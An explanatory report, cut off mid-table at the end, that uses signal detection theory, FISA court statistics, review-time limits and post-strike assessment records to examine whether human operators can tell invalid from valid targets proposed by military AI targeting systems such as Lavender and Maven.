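# Estimating whether operators can recognise invalid targets when combat records lack ground truth

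## What does it mean for an operator to tell valid targets from invalid ones?

Targeting is how armed forces choose whom and what to attack. Software now does part of this work by searching large volumes of intelligence data and proposing people, objects or places as targets. A human operator approves or rejects each proposal. In Gaza the Israeli military has used several such systems, including Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. US forces use the Maven Smart System, which helped them strike about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran in 2026.

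The operator's job is to stop the software's mistakes. Civilian rules on AI also rely on people to do this. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) call effective human oversight a "notorious centerpiece" of ethical guidelines and legislation. Critics of military systems say that some operators approve whatever the software proposes, while armed forces answer that people examine every target independently. Testing either claim requires knowing which proposed targets were invalid, but this is usually unknown.

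A nomination is a person, object or place that the software proposes as a target. It is invalid if it does not meet the stated standard for attack. An operator who can tell the difference rejects a larger share of invalid nominations than of valid ones. An operator whose approval does not depend on validity is rubber-stamping, even if they spend an hour on each file. Fast or frequent approval does not by itself show rubber-stamping, because someone who approves 95% of nominations in a minute each may still be stopping most of the invalid ones if there are few of them.

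### From nomination to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, describes the steps from potential target to strike. Staff open an electronic folder on a potential target and add intelligence until the target qualifies as a candidate. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate, checking that it is what the folder describes. The manual reserves this optional step for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed military and civilian use, because vetting everything would overstretch the agencies. A validation board then compares the candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may attack). The commander approves a ranked list, planners choose weapons and estimate the harm to bystanders, and a unit confirms the target's identity before it strikes. Staff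 then assess the results.

Several people may say yes along the way. The operator here is the first of them, the person who accepts or rejects the software's proposal. After that decision there are a few points at which the truth about a nomination could come out:

| Point on the path | What could reveal validity | Nominations it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | What other intelligence agencies know | High-risk candidates |
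| Validation | Review of the folder against guidance, law and rules | Candidates that got past the operator |
| Identification before the strike | Fresh observation | Targets about to be struck |
| Assessment after the strike | Evidence from the site | Targets already struck |

A nomination that the operator rejects at the outset reaches none of these points. Nobody strikes the target, and there is seldom a reason to check later whether the rejection was right. Even for struck targets, the manual's final phase produces only assessments of target damage, munitions performance and collateral damage, and advice on whether to attack again, not a finding on whether the target was valid.

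### The decision table

Every decision falls into one of four cells. For now, the standard is membership of an armed group, so a nomination is invalid if the person does not belong to the group. In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 people, 100 of whom do not belong to the group, and one operator reviews all the nominations.

| | Operator rejects | Operator approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
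| Invalid | 40 (caught) | 60 (missed) | 100 |
| Valid | 9 (falsely rejected) | 891 (rightly approved) | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

Five quantities describe the table. The invalid share, π, is the fraction of all nominations that are invalid, in this case 0.10. The catch rate, h, is the fraction of invalid nominations that the operator rejects: 40 out of 100, or 0.40. The false-rejection rate, f, is the fraction of valid nominations that the operator rejects: 9 out of 900, or 0.01. The rejection rate R and the approval rate A are fractions of all nominations, and they follow from the other three:

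R = πh + (1 − π)f = 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.049

A = 1 − R = 0.951

Combat records usually contain little beyond the bottom row of the table, and many different tables share that row. Filling in the other cells requires ground truth, which is a reliable finding on whether a target was valid that does not rest on the evidence or the decision being tested.

In this notation, the invalid target is the signal that the operator has to detect, because the question is whether operators catch errors. Rejection is the response to that signal. Readers who know the theory from radar may expect the opposite, with the enemy as the signal.

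The word "sensitivity" can mean two things here. In medicine, it is the share of sick patients whom a test detects, which corresponds to h. In signal detection theory, it is d′, a measure that combines h and f. An operator who rejects every nomination has perfect sensitivity in the medical sense but none in the signal detection sense. Calling h the "catch rate" and d′ "discrimination" avoids the ambiguity.

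### Ability and readiness

The catch rate alone does not measure ability, since anyone can raise it by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, separates the ability to distinguish two kinds of case from a general tendency to give one answer. The theory's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) uses a memory test to illustrate the problem. A participant studies 25 faces, then looks at the same 25 and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is perfect, but a participant with an excellent memory and one with total amnesia who always says yes would both get it. To tell them apart, the test must also include new faces.

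The theory is based on the idea that evidence is noisy. Each file leaves the operator with some amount of doubt about the target. Invalid nominations raise more doubt on average, but a real fighter may have a thin and contradictory file, and a civilian may have a convincing one. The amounts of doubt raised by valid nominations form a bell curve. Those raised by invalid nominations form a second bell curve, which is centred on a higher level of doubt and overlaps the first.

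The operator then needs a cut-off, above which they reject a nomination and below which they approve it. Since the curves overlap, no cut-off sorts every case correctly. Moving it to the left catches more invalid nominations but also rejects more valid ones, and moving it to the right does the reverse. To catch more invalid nominations without rejecting more valid ones, the operator has to reduce the overlap by getting better evidence or interpreting it better.

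Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but h and f reveal where the cut-off sits on each. The conversion uses z-scores. For any fraction p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with that fraction of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

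d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

The second quantity, c, is the bias, or criterion, and measures how far the cut-off lies from the neutral point midway between the curves. With rejection as the response, a positive c means that the operator leans towards approval. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so figures from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same sign convention.

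For the operator in the table, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.01) is −2.326. Then:

d′ = −0.253 + 2.326 = 2.07

c = −½(−0.253 − 2.326) = 1.29

This operator catches only 40% of invalid nominations but has a respectable d′ of 2.07. Shown one invalid and one valid file side by side, they would pick out the invalid one about 93% of the time. With the same ability and a neutral cut-off, they would catch 85% of invalid nominations and wrongly reject 15% of valid ones. Most of the 60 misses are therefore due to where the operator puts the cut-off.

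How to correct an operator's errors depends on their cause. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' cut-off for calling an item faulty. Remedies that address the cut-off would fail if the inspectors had instead lost the ability to see the faults.

The formula alone cannot show whether a c of 1.29 is too high. That depends on how bad each error is and on how many nominations are valid, since a lean towards approval is sensible when nearly all of them are. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar question about people who review posts for Facebook, by working backwards from their decisions to the trade-off that would justify them. Applied to the invented operator with an invalid share of 10%, this method implies that wrongly rejecting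 a valid target is about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly approving an invalid one. Few people would defend that ratio if the wrong approval kills a civilian. If wrongly approving an invalid target were ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting a valid one, the same operator should reject about 86% of invalid nominations and would wrongly reject 16% of valid ones. But the calculation requires π, which is as hard to know as h in real operations.

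### What the formulas assume

The formula for d′ measures ability alone only if both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the second condition "particularly suspect" and note that neither can be tested with yes-or-no decisions, because some pair of equally wide normal curves will fit any single pair of h and f. Checking the widths requires graded answers, such as a confidence rating from 1 to 6 for each nomination, but an approval log has only two grades.

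Unequal widths seem likely in targeting because invalid nominations can include both people with no link to an armed group and a fighter's cousin with the same name. Suppose that the curve for invalid nominations is twice as wide as the curve for valid ones. At the cut-off in the example, with h at 0.40 and f at 0.01, the formula still gives a d′ of 2.07. If the operator becomes stricter and f rises to 0.16, the catch rate rises to 0.66 and the formula gives 1.41. So d′ drops by a third even though the operator reads the files exactly as well as before. Target files may well resemble a case described by Bakalar and colleagues, in which some items are obviously bad, some obviously fine and the rest truly ambiguous. No pair of bell curves can describe that case.

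The formula also gives no usable figure for d′ if either rate is 0 or 1, because the z-score of 0 is minus infinity and that of 1 is plus infinity. Such rates are not rare in targeting. An operator who never rejects a valid nomination in a small sample has an f of 0, and one who approves everything also has an h of 0.

The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases behind the rate. It assumes that a true rate of exactly 0 is unlikely and that a larger sample would have turned up an exception. The correction works tolerably for an occasional extreme value but badly for an operator who approves everything. If an operator approves all of 20 invalid and 900 valid nominations, the correction turns h into 0.025 and f into 0.00056, which gives a d′ of 1.30. That looks like real ability but comes entirely from the unequal sample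 sizes. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers take d′ to be 0 when both rates are 0. According to OECS, frequent extreme rates mean that the task was too easy, the bias too strong or the cases too few, and better data will help more than a better formula.

### Valid by which standard?

So far "invalid" has meant "not a member of the armed group". That is one standard among several, and they come apart in practice.

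Membership is a fact about a person's ties to an organisation, while legal targetability is a judgement under the law of war. A fighter who has surrendered is still a member, but the law protects them. Correct identity means that the file matches the person, for instance that the person now carrying a phone is the one whose history the software analysed. Presence at the location means that the person is there at the moment of the strike. A nomination can meet every other standard and still lead to an attack on a house that the person left an hour earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat these as separate checks, validating targets against law and guidance at one stage and identifying and locating them at another. They also ask for renewed attention to identity and validity during execution because the situation changes.

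Even rules that look legal can mix law with policy. Commanders keep no-strike lists of protected places and things. Germany's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), states that an entity may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking it does not always break the law. An operator who approves a target listed only for policy reasons has made a policy error but not a legal one. The allies also do not fully agree on what a target is. In a later edition of the doctrine, the United States records that it defines the word more narrowly than the alliance does.

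The choice of standard changes the operator's score, sometimes greatly. Suppose the operator makes the same decisions on the same 1,000 nominations, but 200 of the people are absent from the stated location at the time of the strike. In this example, absence is unrelated to membership, and the file contains no information about it.

| Standard for "valid" | Invalid nominations | Of these, rejected | h | f | d′ |
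|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the group | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.07 |
| Present at the location | 200 | about 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both | 280 | about 42 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.29 |

The operator judges membership fairly well but is useless as a check on presence. An army could quote the first row and a critic the second, and both could be right about the same 49 rejections. Anyone who reports a figure for h therefore has to state the standard used. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) reach a similar conclusion for civilian uses of AI. They apply signal detection theory to people who look for unfair outputs, and find that one must first choose a standard of fairness.

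An operator can also score well against a bad standard. Bakalar and colleagues separate how well Facebook's reviewers apply a policy from whether the policy is fair. They treat a policy expert's answer for each post as correct and compare the reviewers' answers with it, which tests only how well the reviewers apply the policy. In targeting, suppose the written standard counts anyone in a fighter's chat group as a member of the armed group. An operator could apply it almost perfectly and still approve many people whom the law protects.

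### Three ways to approve an invalid target

When an operator approves an invalid nomination, the log records the approval and its time. At least three different failures can lead to that entry.

The operator may be unable to tell valid targets from invalid ones. For example, the file may show that the phone changed hands two months ago. An experienced analyst would notice, but this operator lacks the training or the language to understand what that means. The two curves then nearly overlap, and d′ is close to 0. However, we cannot infer the reason from a low d′. Bakalar and colleagues concede that they cannot easily distinguish an inherently hard task from reviewers who rush because they do not care about errors.

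Another operator sees the problem with the phone and approves anyway. Perhaps the commander wants more targets, or the operator fears letting a fighter go or assumes the software used information they don't have. This is a failure of bias. An operator with the same d′ of 2.07 but a c of 3 would catch only about 2.5% of invalid nominations. The nomination probably pushes operators towards approval, since it comes with the software's verdict. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test earlier research suggesting that people shift their cut-off towards an automated aid's diagnosis, but by less than would be optimal. So some deference to an accurate system is reasonable, and people may even show too little of it. In the extreme case, the operator approves everything on orders. Both h and f are then 0, and we cannot infer from the decisions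 what the operator noticed.

In other cases, the operator may have no information that helps tell valid nominations from invalid ones. The screen might show only a name, a score and an address, none of which differs systematically between the two. Even the best analyst would then do no better than chance. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, contrasts a symbolic gesture with a human who is "empowered and positioned to monitor the system in a substantive way", and this operator is not in that position. The absent people in the example are a partial case, because the operator had material on membership but none on presence.

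The ability to tell valid targets from invalid ones is therefore a joint property of the operator, the file and the available time. Laboratory studies treat it that way. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. The researchers used signal detection theory to study how display design affected error detection.

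Short review times, such as those in the testimony about Lavender, are compatible with all three failures, and a unit can have more than one. Each failure needs a different remedy. Training helps an operator who cannot interpret the evidence, but not one who has none. A fuller file would raise d′ for an operator who had only a name and a score, but would do little for one who already sees the problem and approves anyway. The remedy there is to reduce the pressure to approve.

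## What can an approval rate show by itself?

An approval log shows how many nominations an operator received and how many they rejected, but not which of the rejections were right. Invalid nominations contribute πh to the rejection rate and valid ones contribute (1 − π)f, so, as in the decision table:

R = πh + (1 − π)f

The log gives R, but π, h and f are unknown, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Statisticians use the same equation in disease screening to relate the share of positive results from an imperfect test to the share of people who are ill. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper estimates the share of correct answers from the grader's acceptance rate, but only after measuring the grader's error rates on answers already known to be right or wrong.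 An operator's error rates cannot be measured this way from an approval log, because the log does not record which targets were valid.

### One approval rate, many operators

Suppose that 10% of nominations are invalid, again by the standard of membership in the armed group, and that the operator approves 95%. Out of 10,000 nominations, 1,000 are then invalid and the operator rejects 500. All three operators in this table fit those figures:

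| h | f | d′ | Invalid nominations rejected | Invalid nominations approved | Invalid share among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.033 | about 1.0 | 200 | 800 | 8.4% |
| 0.455 | 0.005 | about 2.5 | 455 | 545 | 5.7% |

The first operator might as well draw lots. The third is right in 91% of their rejections. Their logs would look the same.

The last column varies less than d′ does. A perfect judge who rejected only 500 nominations would still approve 500 invalid ones, or 5.3% of the 9,500 approved. At this approval rate, replacing the worst of these operators with a perfect judge would roughly halve the number of invalid targets approved.

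If π is unknown too, the range is far wider. An approval rate of 95% could come from software that gets 2% of its nominations wrong and an operator who catches 90% of the errors, which leaves 0.2% of approved targets invalid. It could also come from software that gets 40% wrong and an operator who rejects targets at random, which leaves 40% of approved targets invalid.

Setting h and f both equal to R solves the equation for any value of π. An operator who rejects targets at random can therefore produce any approval rate, so no approval rate can rule out rubber-stamping. Neither a 30% rejection rate nor a 95% approval rate can prove whether review was careful.

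Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not a much better guide. When 10% of nominations are invalid, an operator who approves everything is right 90% of the time. The operator in the earlier decision table, who caught 40 of 100 invalid nominations, was right 93% of the time. Choi and colleagues found the same problem in their graders. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly on a test where GPT-5.5 got about 81% right, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns of a related problem for analysts who work with AI systems, where identical results can hide different thresholds for accepting evidence.

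### A ceiling on the catch rate

An approval rate does limit how many invalid nominations the operator can have caught. The term (1 − π)f can't be negative, so πh can't exceed R, and therefore:

h ≤ R/π

If an operator approves 99% of 10,000 nominations and 10% of the nominations are invalid, the operator rejects 100 nominations while 1,000 are invalid. Even if every rejection is correct, 900 invalid nominations are approved, and they make up about 9.1% of the approved targets. The share of invalid nominations the operator rejects, h, is therefore at most 0.01/0.10, or a tenth.

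This ceiling on the catch rate is the most that an approval rate can prove, and it may be enough for a critic concerned with how many people were wrongly approved. It requires only a lower bound on π, since a higher π lowers the ceiling. If operators approve 99% of nominations and at least 10% are invalid, they catch at most a tenth of the invalid ones. But π has to refer to the same standard of validity as h, and the ceiling is uninformative when R is at least as large as π. If only 1% of nominations are invalid, an operator who approves 99% could be catching all of them. Anyone defending a 99% approval rate therefore has to argue that the software was nearly always right, because operators who reject so few nominations can't make up for software that is often wrong.

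d′ has no such ceiling. If approval stays at 99% and the invalid share at 10%, d′ grows without limit as the operator's few rejections fall more often on invalid nominations and f approaches 0. It is 1.7 when h is 0.09 and f is 0.0011, 2.4 when h is 0.099 and f is 0.00011, and 3.0 when h is 0.0999 and f is 0.000011. An operator with a d′ of 3.0 is very good at telling invalid nominations from valid ones but rejects only the most flagrant errors, perhaps because of orders or because they think missing a fighter is worse than killing a civilian.

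### How much approval is too much?

A high approval rate can also be the right policy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI output, gives the standard rule for the best cut-off. In the terms used here, the operator should reject a nomination when the evidence in the file is at least β times as likely to come from an invalid nomination as from a valid one, where

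β = (1 − π)/π × (cost of a wrong rejection)/(cost of a wrong approval)

and each cost includes the lost benefit of the right decision. With 10% of nominations invalid and equal costs, β is 9, so the operator should approve unless the evidence against the nomination is strong. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, β falls to 0.9. For two levels of ability, under the equal-width bell curves described earlier, the rule implies these approval rates:

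| | d′ = 1.0 | d′ = 2.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 99% | 93% |
| A wrong approval ten times as bad | 62% | 77% |

If wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, the weaker operator should approve more, because their doubts are seldom a good reason to overrule software that is right 90% of the time. If wrong approvals are much worse, the weaker operator should approve less. So a higher approval rate doesn't show which operator is better at the job. Radiologists seem to follow the same logic. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimate that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false diagnosis, which leads the less skilled ones to diagnose it on weaker evidence. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in their decisions. Using a model of people taking advice from AI, *Beyond AI advice* (2026)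 finds that readiness to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

A critic can still use the table to show that, if a tenth of nominations are invalid, neither operator in it could justify approving 99% of all nominations while believing that wrongly approving a civilian is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting a fighter.

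### When the nominations get worse

One approval rate says little, but a change in the rate might say more if the quality of the nominations changed too. Commanders can cause such a change by lowering the score at which software nominates a person, as Israeli officers have described with Lavender. The new nominations are likelier to be wrong, so π rises. Rearranging the equation shows what should happen next:

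R = f + π(h − f)

If h and f stay constant, R is a linear function of π with slope h − f, which Choi and colleagues call the "discrimination gap". For an operator with an h of 0.40 and an f of 0.01, R rises from 4.9% to 8.8% as π goes from 10% to 20%. For an operator who doesn't discriminate, h − f is 0 and R doesn't change with π. If somebody had measured π in both periods, one could calculate h and f from the two rejection rates. In this example, the slope is 0.039/0.10, or 0.39, so f is 0.049 − 0.10 × 0.39, or 0.01, and h is 0.39 + 0.01, or 0.40.

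This test doesn't require knowing which nominations were invalid. But it works only if h and f stay constant while π changes, and there are good reasons to think they don't. In each row below, π doubles from 10% to 20% and R starts at 4.9%.

| Operator | R afterwards | True h and f afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminates, and nothing else changes | 8.8% | 0.40 and 0.01 |
| Does not discriminate, and nothing else changes | 4.9% | 0.049 and 0.049 |
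| Discriminates, but becomes readier to approve | 4.9% | 0.23 and 0.003 |
| Goes by the software's score alone | 8.8% | 0.11 and 0.08 |

The third operator still has a d′ of 2.07. Perhaps the commander wants the same proportion of approvals as before, so the operator rejects only the worst files and R doesn't change. The fourth operator can't tell valid from invalid among files with similar scores, but trusts low scores less. Suppose the lower threshold doubles the number of nominations from 1,000 to 2,000, and 30% of the new ones are invalid. If this operator rejects 4.9% of the original nominations and 12.7% of the new ones, regardless of validity, R is 8.8%. The slope test would put the operator's gap at 0.39, but the true gap is about 0.02 and comes entirely from the software.

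Doctors call the problem of borderline cases the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that an imperfect test is more likely to misclassify people whose true condition lies near the cut-off for the disease. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many such people take it. In their simulations of a population with 20% disease prevalence, a test detected 85% of people with the disease when many people were near the cut-off and 98% when few were. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant link between how common a disease was and how accurate the test appeared. Lowering a nomination threshold brings in similar borderline cases.

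Operators may also move their own cut-off. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for things like weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When the thing sought was rare, people became much readier to answer that it wasn't there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations compared with conditions in which it appeared about half the time. Their d′ differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, so h and f moved together while ability held steady. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller, but the pattern is consistent.

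An invalid nomination corresponds to the weapon in the luggage. If operators behave like the searchers, they reject more readily as invalid nominations become more common, and R rises faster than the straight-line prediction. Even an operator with a d′ of 0 could then show a rising R by rejecting more nominations, valid and invalid alike.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same shift in people sorting images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. In one analysis, students knew the share of cancerous cells in each block of images. As that share rose, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. In a field experiment, 20% of the unlabelled images were always cancerous, but the researchers varied the share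 in a separate set of images on which participants received feedback. When that share was half instead of a fifth, participants also missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. Rejection rates can therefore change because expectations change, even when π stays the same. For example, operators might reject more targets after hearing a rumour in the unit that the software has got worse.

The direction of the shift isn't certain, either. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which targeting operators rarely do. They also describe sorting experiments without feedback in which people shifted the other way, widening a category to include milder cases as clear ones became scarce. An operator who did this would grow more tolerant of doubtful files as bad ones became common, and R would rise less than expected.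 Other experiments without feedback found no reliable shift. The cause is also disputed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people disengage when they seldom find anything, in which case a run of good nominations would lower attention as well as move the cut-off.

The slope is therefore suggestive at best. If quality is known to have fallen a lot and R stays flat, a commander should worry, because the operators either can't see the difference or aren't acting on it. A rising R is weaker evidence than it looks that operators can tell valid targets from invalid ones.

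### The court that almost never says no

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has already prompted an argument about approval rates. The court decides in secret whether federal agencies may conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes, and it normally hears only the government's side. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, reports that the agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Critics in Congress, the press and universities concluded that the court was a rubber stamp.

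Clarke replies that the requests are not a fair sample of what the agencies would like to do. An application takes time, and losing one embarrasses lawyers who will appear before the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, those lawyers know what the court will accept. The judges also indicate how they are likely to rule before the government files its final version. Weak applications therefore tend to be dropped or improved before they are counted. In the notation used here, π is tiny among the applications that reach a final decision, so a tiny R is unsurprising.

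Walton (2013), writing as the court's presiding judge, made a similar case in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. He wrote that the approval rate of over 99% covered only final applications, and that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months. He also conceded that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call".

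Official statistics now count both ways. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance, changing eight of the orders. It also gives the courts' own count, which starts from 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. What looks like a single rejection rate is really a choice:

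| What counts as a rejection in 2025 | Rejections | R |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of a final application for electronic surveillance | 0 of 250 | 0% |
| Full denial of a proposed application | 3 of 257 | 1.2% |
| Full or partial denial | 18 of 257 | 7.0% |
| Any denial or modification | 100 of 257 | 38.9% |

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which keeps the second count, also counts a proposal as denied if the government dropped it after learning that the court would refuse it. This probably explains part of the jump The Washington Times (2018) reported, from 21 rejections in the court's first four decades to 26 full and 50 partial denials in 2017 alone.

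Even the fuller count can't show whether the judges catch the applications they should. The court granted 74% of comparable proposals unchanged in 2024 (228 of 308) and 61% in 2025. The government may have sent weaker applications, or the judges may have become stricter, and the totals are consistent with either explanation. Clarke points out that judges approved 99.93% of ordinary criminal wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012, so the secret court is not unusual. He accepts that a sceptic could call both processes rubber stamps. But evidence from an ordinary wiretap usually reaches a trial, where the defendant can challenge it. That seldom happens with intelligence surveillance, or with a nomination that an operator has approved.

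Clarke's defence carries over reasonably well to the later stages of targeting, where officers prepare a folder for a validation board and have a reputation to lose. It works poorly for the first operator, who reviews nominations from software. A bad nomination has no consequences for the software, and a commander who wants more targets can have it produce thousands. The software's threshold does filter out weak cases, but whoever chose it may have done so to keep the operators supplied with nominations.

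The court's figures suggest that an army that wants its approval rate to be informative should also publish how many nominations were sent back or withdrawn. A log with only two outcomes doesn't show when an operator sent a nomination back for more intelligence and approved it a day later, or when an analyst withdrew one after a sceptical phone call. Counting these cases would show more accurately how often review changes anything, though an operator could also send files back at random.

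### Decision time

Critics of military AI often cite how long operators took to review targets as well as how often they approved them. The best-known figure is the 20 seconds per target in testimony about Lavender. Review time adds evidence that the approval rate can't provide, because it limits what the operator could have checked.

An operator reading four words a second gets through about 80 words in 20 seconds. If the sign that a phone has changed hands is on the third page of the file, the operator won't find it. Suppose 30% of invalid nominations have a visible fault on the first screen and the rest look valid until somebody reads further. An operator who reads only the first screen can catch all of the first group, but will reject the rest only as often as valid nominations. With f at 0.01, h can't exceed 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 0.31. This ceiling doesn't depend on π, so it is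 a useful addition to h ≤ R/π, but calculating it requires knowing what the file looked like and how long each check takes.

Below that ceiling, quick decisions can still be informed. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) tested expert radiologists who viewed mammograms for half a second or for as long as they liked. The experts beat chance after half a second, though the signal was weak, and the study found no consistent benefit from longer viewing. Such quick judgements were not very stable in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, in which 39 radiologists rated the same images twice after half-second views. Only 13 met the study's minimum standard for consistency between their two sets of ratings.

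A mammogram is also easier to judge at a glance than a target file. All the evidence is in one picture, and the expert has seen thousands of others and learned the outcomes of many of them. A target file may combine phone records, intercepted messages in another language and a history of addresses, and its reader seldom learns the outcome. Experience can help an operator work faster, but they still can't assess records they haven't opened.

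An average review time also doesn't show how the time was divided between files. An operator who spends 10 seconds on each of 95 files and three and a half minutes on each of the other five averages 20 seconds. The operator may have sensibly spent longer on files that looked wrong, or those five may have loaded slowly. A long average is no more conclusive, since a file can stay open while the operator fills in a form. Where no log exists, staffing figures can give an upper limit on the average. Ten operators working 12-hour shifts have 7,200 minutes in total, so if they process 1,000 nominations, they can't average more than 7.2 minutes on each. A record of which documents the operator opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than any of these figures, because it would show which checks were possible on each nomination.

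## Why do checks after a strike seldom show whether the target was valid?

Armed forces mostly use the evidence from a strike to find out whether the weapon worked and whether civilians died. That evidence, which includes video, wreckage, bodies and sometimes survivors, ought to also reveal what an approval log can't, which is how many approved targets were invalid. But if a missile kills a man with no link to an armed group while he is driving alone, the armed forces will find that the weapon worked and will record him as a militant unless somebody disputes it.

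### Battle damage assessment

US doctrine calls the check on a weapon's effects battle damage assessment, and divides it into three stages. Suppose that planners have mistaken a bakery for a bomb factory:

| Stage | Question | Answer for the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | How much of the target did the weapon destroy? | The building has collapsed |
| Functional damage | Can the target still do its job, and if not, for how long? | Nobody can make bombs there |
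| Target system | How much weaker is the wider system that the target belonged to? | Bomb attacks continue |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that "performs a function for the adversary", and assessors take that function for granted at all three stages. They could describe the ruins correctly each time without learning that the building was a bakery. Continuing enemy attacks might make someone suspicious, but the enemy could also have other factories or a stockpile.

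Damage can expose a mistake when a valid target would have reacted visibly to the strike. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation of the US air war against the Islamic State (ISIS), describes a strike on a supposed car bomb in West Mosul in February 2017. If the car had been full of explosives, the strike should have set off a second explosion, but it didn't. The military's review of the footage found no evidence of a bomb. Khan learned that the car belonged to a family fleeing the fighting and that the strike killed seven people.

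A task force near Raqqa misread the same clue in November 2016. It hit a truck that had left a suspected explosives factory, saw what looked like secondary explosions, and used them to get approval for strikes on three buildings. A later review found that the apparent explosions were reflections from a nearby building and that the factory was more likely a cotton gin. The task force continued to call the gin a legitimate target because ISIS reportedly controlled three-quarters of Syria's cotton production, in effect changing the standard for validity after the strike.

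Strikes on people seldom leave even this much physical evidence. From the air, a strike that kills a fighter looks like one that kills his neighbour, and assessors can be wrong about who died. In April 2016 the US military reported killing Neil Prakash, an Australian ISIS recruiter, in a house in East Mosul. He was found alive months later, crossing from Syria into Turkey. The strike had killed four civilians, although Prakash was a valid target under the membership standard.

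Strike footage has the same limits when armed forces release it to the public. In the first month of the war in Gaza, the Israeli military published more than 600 clips of its strikes to demonstrate their precision. *Patterns of harm analysis*, by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, matched the clips to reports from the ground and identified at least 17 incidents in which a total of at least 448 civilians died. The clips were good evidence of where the bombs landed but not of who was inside the buildings. The army reportedly stopped assessing damage from strikes on junior targets in Gaza.

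### Civilian casualty reviews

The US military reviews reports of civilian deaths in a separate process. Through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, the Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 such reviews, covering airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. A review starts when the military notices a possible civilian casualty or, more often, when an outside organisation, a news outlet or someone on social media alleges one. Airwars reports that it referred more than 70% of the civilian harm cases the US military investigated. The military will probably not review a death that nobody outside notices.

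Reviewers check whether the military has a record of a strike at the reported time and place. They may then consult surveillance video, still images, the strike team's chat messages and the original intelligence. They call a report "credible" if the strike "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. In the files that the Times obtained, 216 reports, about 16%, met that standard. Reviewers rejected many others because they had no record of a matching strike or considered the evidence too vague or weak. Such a rejection does not establish that the dead were fighters.

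Khan found serious weaknesses in how reviewers gathered evidence. The command that had approved a strike often reviewed it too. Reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, even when the footage was too short to tell. They recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases.

Better evidence would improve the count of civilian deaths, but it would not turn that count into a measure of validity, because a strike can fall into any of four groups:

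| | A review finds civilian deaths | No review, or no such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Valid target | A passer-by walks into the blast | A fighter dies alone |
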